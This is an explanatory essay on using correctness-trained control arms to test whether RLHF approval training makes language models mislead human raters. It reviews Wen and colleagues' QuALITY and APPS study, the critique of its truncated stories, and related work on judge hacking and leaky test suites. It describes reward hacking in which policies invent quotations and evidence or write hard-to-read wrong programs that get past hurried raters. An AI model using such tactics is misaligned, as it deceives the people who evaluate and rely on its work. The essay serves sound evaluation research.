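# Correctness-trained control policies as a test of whether approval training exploits human raters

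## Why rising approval needs a control

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people approve of, but people sometimes approve of wrong answers. If approval rises after this training, the answers may have improved, or the wrong ones may have become harder to reject. A correctness-trained control is a second model that has the same starting point and training, except that its reward depends on whether its answers are right. Researchers then compare how often people accept wrong answers from each model.

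### How feedback training works

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the process into three steps. First, developers take a model that already answers questions instead of just continuing a text. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer y given a prompt x. The starting policy is the model before reinforcement learning begins. The approval arm of an experiment is the policy trained on approval or on a proxy for approval.

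The reward model is usually also a language model. Developers train it on pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. The standard loss for a pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, so after enough pairs the model tends to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people liked. It can then score any answer without a person present.

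Some developers skip this step and use an existing language model as the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave model judges a school maths problem with a proposed solution, asked whether the final answer was correct, and turned the balance between "Yes" and "No" in the judge's output into a reward between 0 and 1. At each training step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. For each problem, the optimizer subtracted the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divided the result by their standard deviation. It then adjusted the policy to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

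That calculation doesn't include whether an answer is correct, so it reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as a right one that gets the same score from the judge. This is why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats wrongly accepted answers as the errors that matter most in a reward signal. Accepting a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat a mistake, while rejecting a right one withholds a reward the policy deserved.

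Most RLHF recipes therefore hold the policy back with a penalty. The optimizer maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

over answers that the policy itself writes. Here π is the current policy and π_ref a fixed reference, often the starting policy. The average of the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference; practitioners call it the KL distance, although it lacks some of the formal properties of a distance. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty limits how far the policy travels, but it does not steer it towards right answers, and Lambert regards some over-optimization as unavoidable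 in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned approximation.

### Correctness, judgement and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often conflate when they talk about "better answers". Correctness is what the developers want, and it can be established by a gold answer, a full test suite or experts without a time limit. Human evaluation is the judgement of raters with limited time. The training reward is the signal the optimizer receives. For example, a computer program is correct if it passes every test in a thorough suite. A rater may accept or reject it after ten minutes of checking, and the training reward may depend only on the two simplest tests.

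The last two are easy to confuse, and in experiments with model judges they can coincide, because the same judge may supply both the training rewards and the evaluations that researchers count. With human raters they are distinct, because the policy trains against a proxy rather than against the people who later evaluate it. A weakness it finds in the proxy will fool those people only if they share it. Wen and colleagues expect that they often will, since the proxy was learned from human judgements.

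The definitions that follow are easiest to see in a count of answers. Suppose raters judge 100 answers from a starting policy, then 100 answers to the same questions from a trained policy. The invented numbers below show two versions of the trained policy.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Approval | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60% | 40% |
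| Trained policy, more answers right | 60 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 70% | 40% |
| Trained policy, more errors accepted | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 70% | 60% |

Approval is the share of all answers that raters accept. The approval gain is its rise from the starting policy to the trained one, here 10 percentage points in both versions. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. It is 20 out of 50 for the starting policy and 30 out of 50 in the last row. This differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 30 out of 70 in the last row. Wen and colleagues define the false-positive rate the same way in words, but the formula beside their definition uses the symbol for the training reward instead of the one for human judgement.

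In the middle row, approval rose because the policy got 75 questions right instead of 50. In the last row, correctness is unchanged, and the gain comes entirely from ten wrong answers that raters would previously have rejected. Someone who sees only the approval column cannot tell the two policies apart.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the relation as a formula. If c is the share of right answers, t the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and f the false-positive rate, then

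approval = c · t + (1 − c) · f.

Approval can rise through any of the three. It can exceed correctness by at most 1 − c, so a policy that is nearly always right can gain little by persuasion. Zhou measured how large this gap can become through training. A model with 4 billion parameters answered school maths problems in a format that deliberately suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and trained on its own verdicts. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Even if the judge accepted every right answer at the end, more than 70% of all the answers must have been wrong but accepted. When the model wrote out its reasoning and began at an accuracy of 0.836, the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 0.086.

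Correctness can even fall while the reward climbs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on harder maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. On held-out problems, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to decline, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable indicators of which answers were right.

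An error that a judge accepts can look like an ordinary mistake rather than a trick. In one of Wang's problems, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge in the main experiments gave it a reward of 0.82.

### Rival explanations of a higher false-positive rate

Suppose an experiment finds the pattern in the last row, with human raters accepting 40% of wrong answers before training and 60% after it. Calling this rise exploitation means attributing it to training on the raters' approval, without implying any intent. At least five other explanations fit these percentages.

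Any reinforcement learning might have had this effect, whatever the reward. Optimization concentrates a policy's output, and Wang's runs show how easily one can attribute that change to the wrong cause. After 50 steps under one of the judges, the accuracy of the larger policy's random samples had risen by 0.23, but the accuracy of its greedy answers (produced by always picking the most probable next word) had changed by 0.035, which was not statistically detectable. The random samples had mostly moved closer to answers that the policy already favoured. The same sharpening appeared when Wang trained on gold answers without a judge. Sharpening could also raise the false-positive rate, since samples with fewer stray errors give a rater less to catch.

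The errors that remain after training may be the harder ones to spot. Suppose the starting policy gives 50 wrong answers, 30 with an obvious slip, of which raters accept 6, and 20 with a subtle one, of which they accept 14. Training then corrects 25 of the obvious slips and changes nothing else. Raters accept 15 of the 25 wrong answers left, 1 obvious and 14 subtle, so the false-positive rate rises from 40% to 60% even though no wrong answer has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on the both-wrong set, the questions that both policies answer wrongly. In the example, the starting policy's rate on those 25 questions was already 60%, so the rise disappears. The errors on those questions can still change, though. A policy that used to fail a question through a careless slip may now fail it through a plausible misreading.

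Fluency can also raise approval. Much of what preference training changes is style, and Lambert gives an example of how large the change can be. A raw model that has to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 names George W. Bush and then continues into unrelated scraps of web text. A model with full post-training gives the same name in two clean sentences. If raters rely on polish when they are short of time, they will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones when the prose is tidier, even where nobody rewarded the errors themselves.

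Approval may also rise because the raters have changed. People who judge the starting policy's answers one week and the trained policy's the next may have grown tired or come to expect that the answers are usually right. Experiments with a frozen model judge rule this out because the judge does not change. Human studies have to address it in their design, for instance by mixing the two policies' answers and hiding which policy wrote each one.

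A faulty training setup can also produce the pattern. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the reading-comprehension experiments of Wen and colleagues. They report that the stories had been cut so short that roughly 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model did not see the story at all. A policy trained this way cannot learn to be right, so what it learns about sounding right may be weak evidence about feedback training in a working pipeline.

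The last explanation is exploitation, in which the reward favoured convincing errors. Raters have blind spots, and the reward model learns them from the raters' judgements. The optimizer then makes answers that fall into those blind spots more likely, and the raters at the end accept them. This last step requires errors shaped against one evaluator to work on another, and Zhou found that this happens between language models. After a policy was trained on its own verdicts, judges from other model families, which had played no part in the training, also accepted its wrong answers more often. The rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for a Llama model and from 0.76 to 0.92 for a Gemma model. This makes the same effect plausible for human raters but doesn't establish it.

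A before-and-after comparison measures only the total rise of 20 points, and all six explanations can contribute to it at once. More questions and more raters would narrow the margin of error, but they would not show how much each explanation contributed. The starting policy differs from the trained one in too many ways to separate the causes: it has had no reinforcement learning, it makes more elementary mistakes, its prose is rougher, and raters may have rated its answers at a different time.

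### Changing only the reward

The correctness arm replaces that baseline with a closer one. Researchers train a second copy of the starting policy with the same prompts, optimizer, number of steps and KL penalty. They change the reward to 1 if the answer matches the gold answer or passes the full test suite, and 0 otherwise. Raters judge the outputs of both arms under the same conditions.

Write f₀ for the false-positive rate of the starting policy, f_A for that of the approval arm and f_C for that of the correctness arm. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two rises:

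(f_A − f₀) − (f_C − f₀) = f_A − f_C.

Suppose f₀ is 40%, f_A is 60% and f_C is 52%. Then 12 of the 20 points of increase also appear when training uses no one's approval, which leaves 8. Subtracting f_C from f_A removes effects common to both arms. Raters who have grown more trusting are more trusting towards both, and a truncated prompt handicaps both. The same applies if reinforcement learning removes easy mistakes or smooths the prose regardless of the reward. Since the researchers changed only the reward, they attribute the remaining 8 points to it.

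Zhou ran this kind of comparison with a model judge, using the same algorithm and data for both rewards. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the judge's acceptance rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. Training on exact match with the gold answer raised accuracy by 0.03 and changed the gap between acceptance and accuracy by less than 0.01. Zhou concludes that the inflation comes from the judge's reward, not from preference optimization itself.

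A control can also show that a result does not support a conclusion. In Wang's experiments, neither of two policies became detectably more accurate when trained with any judge. When gold answers supplied the reward instead, the larger policy gained 0.054 in accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' rewards were the reason it had not improved. The smaller policy gained 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059), which is not a detectable improvement, so its flat accuracy under the judges is not evidence against them. Wang did not record how often a judge would have accepted the gold-trained policies' answers, so this control applies to accuracy but not to the false-positive rate. Kenton and colleagues also replaced the judge's reward with gold answers, but to estimate the best accuracy their judge-trained policies could reach.

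All of these experiments used a language model as the evaluator. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy on correctness, but had people evaluate its answers.

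## The human-rater study that used a correctness-trained control

Wen and colleagues presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Most of it compares policies before and after approval training. The claim that the reward itself caused the rise in accepted errors depends on the correctness-trained control, but that control appears in an appendix, with fewer questions and little detail.

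### Two tasks and three approval rewards

The reading task uses QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). From each question's four answer choices, Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. Three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answer. The policy picks an option and writes an argument for it. The output counts as correct if the choice is right, regardless of the argument's quality.

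The programming task uses APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. For each problem, the policy writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of that problem's tests. Problems have 34 tests on average.

Both starting policies were small models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments for the reading task, and Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference solutions for the programming task. They then trained both models with proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF at the time, using 8,525 questions for reading and 2,165 problems for programming.

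The reading task had two approval arms. One trained against a task-specific reward model, which was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. Those verdicts came from an earlier study whose raters had no time limit. The other arm trained against a general reward model, which was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

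No comparable collection of human verdicts existed for APPS, so the researchers wrote a rule that imitates raters. In a pilot study, people mostly checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the APPS suite and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the starting policy's programs passed it. The rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts of the raters in the study, compared with 0.63 between two human raters and 0.49 for the full test suite. So the rule is a fair substitute for a hurried rater, but the APPS training reward did not use any human verdicts.

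### How people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task and kept 35 after a training round. They dropped people whose accuracy was too low, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They hired 20 students for the programming task and kept 10. Reading raters had three minutes to review the question, the passage, both options, and the policy's answer and argument. Programming raters had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program. Raters didn't know which policy had written an output and never judged the same question twice.

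Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only answers above 50% count as approval, so a rater who chose 50%, labelled "I'm not sure" on the reading form, counts as not approving. This rule makes little difference to the main experiments as reported, but it matters for the correctness arm.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each dataset. The starting policy and the trained policy were both right on about 100 of them and both wrong on about another 100, and only one of the two was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the raters' verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and error rates for an ordinary mix of questions. They calculated the false-positive rate only from the questions both policies got wrong, so each rate rests on about 100 questions.

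### What approval training changed

| Task and training reward | Approval gain (points) | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three experiments. Under the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to Wen and colleagues.

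The approval gains look small next to the increases of 18 to 24 points in the false-positive rate, but the two are consistent. The error rate counts both the wrong answers that raters accept and the right answers they reject. The change in the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted is therefore half of the change in approval plus the change in the error rate minus the change in correctness. For the general reward model, where correctness fell by 1.8 points, this is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, so nearly all of the 9.4-point approval gain came from wrong answers.

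With the task-specific reward model, if correctness did not change, accepted wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while accepted right answers fell by 4.8. Raters who had merely grown more trusting, or who had been swayed by smoother prose in general, should have accepted more right answers too. The estimate is rough because it assumes unchanged correctness and carries the sampling error of both rates, but it is some evidence against those two explanations in this experiment.

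Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of raters under the task-specific reward model, 76% under the general one and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests on the raters gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Raters did not try less hard with the trained policies. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes either way, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

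The raters' comments give some idea of what changed in the outputs. On reading questions, answers from both the starting policy and the approval arm contained made-up evidence. The starting policy's evidence was often irrelevant, and its answers sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The approval arm's answers argued consistently for one option. Its answer to a question about what would happen if money moved towards open-access journals included a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

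In one programming example, both programs were wrong. The starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was neatly divided into functions, and the rater found the mistake in one of them. The approval arm's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were hard to follow, so the rater resorted to writing tests, all of which the program passed. In general, the approval arm's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. They also contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

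All of these results still compare the approval arms with the starting policy, so they need the control.

### The correctness arm

Wen and colleagues trained the control by rerunning the reinforcement learning with correctness as the reward. The policy received a reward on QuALITY only if it chose the right option, and on APPS only if its program passed every test. People then judged its outputs on 160 of the 250 questions, chosen at random.

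In the correctness-trained control, correctness rose on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than under the approval rewards. The researchers conclude that the imperfect approval rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led the policies to exploit human weaknesses.

The researchers describe these results in words and give the values only in a chart, so the text contains no figure for f_C, the correctness arm's false-positive rate. They also report no significance test of the difference between the arms. The sample was small. If the 160 questions kept the proportions of the original 250, the starting policy and the approval arm had both answered about 64 of them wrongly. A false-positive rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points on 64 answers, so this sample can establish a large difference between the arms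 but not a small one. The researchers do not report whether the same people judged the correctness arm's outputs during the same period as the others. If those outputs were judged later, a change in the raters would not have affected both arms equally.

#### Reading raters were often unsure

The correctness reward on QuALITY depended only on the option the policy chose, so it did not reward better arguments. Wen and colleagues found that the arguments were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure". They counted these responses as non-approval, which lowers the false-positive rate even if raters caught no additional errors.

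Suppose raters see 100 wrong answers from the approval arm, accept 65 and reject 35. They then see 100 wrong answers from the correctness arm, accept 40, reject 20 and mark 40 as unsure. The false-positive rate would be 65% for the approval arm and 40% for the correctness arm, even though the raters rejected more of the approval arm's wrong answers. If they had to guess on the 40 unsure answers and accepted half, the correctness arm's rate would be 60%. So 20 of the 25 points between the arms would come from how the study counts unsure answers.

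An unsure verdict is still better than a confident wrong one, because an unsure person can go and check. But it doesn't show that raters can spot this policy's errors, and a single false-positive rate doesn't distinguish unsure verdicts from rejections. Reporting the proportion of each on wrong answers would show the difference.

#### Programming raters were better calibrated

On APPS, raters who judged the correctness arm's programs became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Wen and colleagues do not explain why, but the difference in rewards may be the reason. A rater who writes two or three simple tests learns something from a pass only if wrong programs tend to fail such tests. The approval reward made a pass less informative because it gave full credit to programs that passed the two simplest tests and failed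 the rest, while the correctness reward gave those programs no credit.

For example, if 100 programs from an approval arm include 35 that are right and 40 that are wrong but pass simple tests, a rater who accepts every program that passes will be right about 35 of the 75 they accept, or 47%. If a correctness arm produces 45 right programs and only 20 wrong ones that pass, the same rater will be right about 45 of 65, or 69%. The rater's confidence is then better founded even though their method hasn't changed. Part of the improvement comes from the extra right programs and would occur even if the wrong ones were just as likely to pass simple tests as before.

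The calibration result needs some caution because of how the study paid its raters. At full confidence, a programming verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence, it earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. Someone interested only in the money would have claimed full confidence every time, since even a coin-toss guess earned an average of $5 at full confidence and $3 at 75%. The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities. The payment rule was apparently the same for every policy, so it doesn't by itself explain why confidence improved with the correctness arm, but it makes the ratings a weak measure of calibration.

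#### The control changes different things on the two tasks

On APPS, both rewards are based on running the program against tests. One requires the program to pass the full test suite, while the other requires it to pass only the two simplest tests in that suite. The rewards therefore differ only for programs that pass both simple tests but fail a harder one. Those programs are the most likely to get past a rater who tries a few easy inputs, so the APPS comparison is a fairly direct test of whether rewarding them makes raters accept more errors.

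On QuALITY, the approval reward scores both the choice and the argument, while the correctness reward scores only the choice. Raters spend much of their three minutes on the argument. If they accept fewer of the correctness arm's errors, the approval reward may have taught the other arm to argue deceptively, or it may only have given that arm practice at arguing, which the correctness arm did not get. A policy rewarded for clear and honest arguments would also have had this practice, and raters might have accepted more of its errors too. The reading control is therefore weaker evidence about exploitation than the programming control, even if the difference between its arms is larger.

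### The dispute over the training setup

The strongest public challenge to the study concerns the approval arms rather than the control. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally planned to extend the reading experiment to feedback from AI judges. They reran the released code with the general reward model and, as in the published results, the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat. Oddly, their trained policies each chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions, with some favoring A and others B. The released starting policy already chose B 88.5% of the time.

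They traced this to missing information. The code cut each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not this much. They showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one settled the answer unambiguously. The 86–88% figure for unanswerable questions comes from this check. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but when it had the full story, it chose the right option in 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions.

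The reward models were given none of the story, so they could not detect when a policy was guessing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll regard both problems as bugs that would push any policy towards persuasion, and believe the reported effects are probably much too large as a result.

Their objection to the programming experiment is milder. The code limited both the problem description and the program to 384 tokens. They report that this shortened about 35% of problem descriptions in their summary, but roughly 30% in their more detailed account. They suggest that the limit on output may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on APPS.

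#### The repaired run

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repaired the reading experiment. They gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B so that the story would fit, and had the policy reason before choosing an option. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, training on approval raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose as well.

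This result covers only one of the three experiments, and no people judged the outputs, so the false-positive rate in the repaired setup is unknown. At 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers are still wrong, and raters might accept those more or less often than before. The repair also changed the model and the prompts, not just the missing text.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers kept the new model and prompts, shortened the policy's stories again and withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement to 72%. But accuracy also no longer fell during training. The stories were as incomplete as in the original experiment, so the change of model or prompts must have been enough to prevent the fall. This doesn't fit the claim in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible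 for the reward hacking they reproduced. They did not test the model and the prompts separately, partly because each run needed eight large graphics processors for about three days.

Their definition of reward hacking requires the reward to rise while accuracy falls. It excludes a policy whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive, which the false-positive rate is meant to detect. The absence of reward hacking in the run with shortened stories is therefore weak evidence about what human raters would have done.

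#### The authors' reply

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* was first posted on LessWrong on 1 December 2025, with a reply from the team behind the original study. They argue that the experiment was meant to involve flawed supervision. They had not prompted the policies to deceive, fine-tuned them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. The rewards were flawed, but the policies later fooled people who were not part of the training, which the team considers an unintended result.

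The researchers defend their setup as realistic, saying that truncation is common in popular reinforcement-learning software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also point to earlier experiments in which human judges could not read the full passage. They accept that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable, and describe their study as a model organism, a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it.

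The reply is persuasive about intent, because using a reward that can be exploited is not the same as asking for exploitation, and real reward models have blind spots too. It is less persuasive about realism, because the study's raters had three minutes with the passage and could at least look for a quotation, whereas the reward model had no passage at all. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll add that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Without something like it, the policy is not penalized for inventing quotations.

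Chandna, Fluri and Carroll slightly overstate the case when they write that the original paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing passage. In an appendix table, Wen and colleagues list the reward model's input as the question, options, answer and argument, with no passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's input, although the code supplied a shortened one, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The table also doesn't show how much of each story was missing.

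### What the correctness arm settles in this dispute

Neither the critique nor the reply discusses the correctness arm, although it bears on both. It does answer the possible objection that the optimizer was broken. Wen and colleagues point out that training on correctness raised correctness, so their implementation appears to work. Accuracy in the approval arms stayed flat for some reason connected with the reward.

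The correctness arm improved on QuALITY even though it may have read the same shortened stories as the approval arm, which settled the answer to only about 12–14% of the questions. A policy that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score 56–57%, compared with about 52% for the starting policy, so the shortened stories could explain a small improvement. A larger one would need another source. The opening of a story may favour one answer without settling it. Correct options may be worded differently from wrong ones, so that a policy rewarded on gold answers learns to recognize them without the story. The model may also remember some of the stories from its original training. The written results don't state how much correctness rose, so it is unclear whether any of these other sources was needed.

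The missing story text may also help explain the raters' uncertainty. A policy that guesses, or picks the right option from its wording, has no basis for explaining why the answer is right, so it must invent an argument or write a vague one. Wen and colleagues attribute the unconvincing explanations to a reward that ignored them, but the missing text may have contributed just as much. With the full story, the correctness-trained policy might have produced better arguments even without being rewarded for them, and raters might then have accepted more of its wrong answers too.

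The control also can't show that the approval reward was realistic. The gold answers came from people who had read the whole passage, so the correctness reward carried information about the story that the reward models never had. The arms therefore differed both in whether the reward depended on approval and in whether it had any connection with the text. If raters accepted more errors from the approval arm, the cause could be human weaknesses that the reward model had learned, as the original study concludes, or a reward model that lacked the evidence, as the critique suggests. Telling these apart would require training both arms with the full story available to the policies and the reward model, and then having people judge the outputs. The repaired run had only an approval arm and no human judges.

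The control is more useful for the objection about programming. If both arms worked under the same 384-token limits, both were under pressure to write short programs, and that pressure alone can't explain why raters accepted more errors from one arm. The limits could still affect the two arms differently. A policy that sees only part of a problem may be able to write a program that passes two simple tests, but rarely one that passes all 34. On such a problem, the approval arm learns to write partial solutions, while the correctness arm is rarely rewarded and learns almost nothing. Subtracting one false-positive rate from the other would not remove that effect.

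Researchers could check part of this with existing programs. Wen and colleagues counted the helper functions and measured the complexity of wrong programs from the starting policy and the approval arm, but did not report either measure for the correctness arm. If the correctness arm's wrong programs are as tangled as the approval arm's, the token limit or reinforcement learning in general is the more likely cause. If they are as readable as the starting policy's, the cause is probably the two-test reward.

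## Building the correctness arm

Building a correctness arm requires deciding what counts as correct, what to keep identical between the arms, how to handle the remaining differences, and when to stop training. Each decision affects how to interpret a difference in accepted errors.

### What counts as correct

When a question has one short answer, a gold answer is the easiest label to use, but a program still has to find the policy's answer in its text and can misread it. Wang used GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, and at first required the answer to follow the marker "####", as it does in the dataset's own solutions. Some policies stopped writing the marker during training, so the program counted their correct answers as wrong. Wang then switched to a lenient rule that takes the last number in the text when the marker is missing. That rule fails on a solution that ends with "240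 oysters in 2 hours", because it reads the answer as 2.

These mistakes can badly distort the false-positive rate, because a correct answer that the program has marked wrong counts as a false positive when the judge accepts it. Wang and a language-model agent read 300 answers that the lenient rule had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, and found that 17 were right. Twelve of the 17 came from a sample of 50 answers that the larger policy had written under the strongest judge, so about a quarter of the apparent false positives in that sample were correct. In a study with human raters, someone should read a sample of the answers from each arm that the program marked wrong and the raters accepted.

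#### Test suites

Programs are usually labeled correct if they pass a test suite, but a small suite lets some wrong programs through. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect on training. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. Zhang trained one arm on the original tests and the other on the added tests, with the same model, tasks, random seeds and number of steps. The reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but on held-out tasks that arm scored only 0.20 points lower (90% interval from 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher). So the weak tests inflated the reward without detectably harming ability, at least in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps.

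The added tests also had errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in the main experiment that passed the original tests and failed the added ones, and confirmed a real bug in only 47.57% of them (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5). An earlier version of the audit put this share at 68.84%. Many of the other programs failed because an added test rejected correct code, used an input that the task did not allow, or ran out of time. A "full test suite" therefore needs to be checked both for accepting incorrect programs and for rejecting correct ones.

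A weak test suite is a particular problem for a correctness arm because it rewards programs that pass a few easy tests and fail harder ones, as the approval reward did in Wen and colleagues' APPS experiment. The weaker the suite, the more the two arms resemble each other, and the more f_A − f_C understates the effect of the approval reward.

Researchers can find tasks with weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting policy and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the fraction that failed the added ones. This fraction predicted where wrong programs would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Researchers can then repair the flagged tasks or drop them from both arms.

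Larger programming tasks have worse labels. In SWE-Gym, a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and tests it can't see determine the reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited these tests with two families of language models, which had to back up each suspected error by running code. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. The description of one task called for a warning but didn't give its wording, and a hidden test required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning. Only two earned a reward, and both had reproduced the sentence. Four others failed only that test.

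Wrong fixes also passed. Zhang and colleagues counted 26.1% of the distinct passing fixes in one set of audited tasks as wrong, and could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. These verdicts are uncertain. When two of the researchers independently checked 15 fixes the audit had called wrong, one agreed with the audit on 10 and the other on 12.

A common shortcut for removing faulty tasks is to drop those that a model never solves. In SWE-Gym this removed many faulty labels but few that affected training, because the policy learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets 0. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the original training set but supplied 19.5% of the groups from which the policy could learn. Zhang and colleagues found that training on audited tasks gave held-out scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the same number of original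 tasks of similar difficulty. The shortcut gave no such gain on average. A correctness arm trained on faulty tests would therefore probably be less capable than it should be, which would make its comparison with the approval arm harder to interpret.

#### Expert labels

Experts can supply labels where no short answer or test exists. They can settle the answer to each question once, in advance, and researchers can then use it like any other gold answer. But experts can't realistically grade everything a policy writes during training, since even a 150-step run in Wang's experiments produced 9,600 answers. An expert who grades free text is also a kind of rater, so a policy trained on those grades would still be learning from approval, though better-informed approval.

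Human labels also contain errors, and studies disagree about how much these errors harm training. Some reported that policies learn almost as well from wrong labels as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, traced this result to correct answers in the supposedly wrong data. When the labels really were wrong, models did 8–10% worse on maths benchmarks than models trained on clean data. In Text2SQL, the task of turning questions into database queries, real annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

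Researchers should evaluate both arms with the same label, the most reliable one available, regardless of which label the reward uses. They can label the few hundred answers shown to raters more carefully than the thousands of samples used in training.

### What to keep identical

Zhang's experiment is a good template because the arms differ only in which tests decide the reward. The checklist below applies the same principle to a study with raters.

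| Item | Keep the same in both arms | Common way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | The exact model, after any supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning one arm further to teach it a format |
| Prompts | Questions, their order, and instructions | Filtering out questions according to each arm's own reward |
| Context length | How much of the question and source text the policy receives, and how much it may write | An output limit that one grader penalizes and the other ignores |
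| Optimizer | Algorithm, learning rate, batch size, KL penalty | Tuning these settings for one reward only |
| Budget | Answers per question, steps, and number of runs | One run of the control against several of the approval arm |
| Format | Required layout and the penalty for breaking it | An answer checker that needs a marker the judge doesn't need |
| Information | Source material given to the policy | An approval grader that sees less than the raters will |
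| Evaluation | Held-out questions, sampling method, raters, correctness label | Rating the arms at different times |

The prompt's instructions need checking because they may ask for persuasion. Kenton and colleagues told their policy that it had to convince a judge of its solution and that an opponent would look for errors in it. If both arms receive such a prompt, the comparison still isolates the effect of the reward. But the correctness arm is then also told to persuade, so its false-positive rate may be higher than with a neutral prompt.

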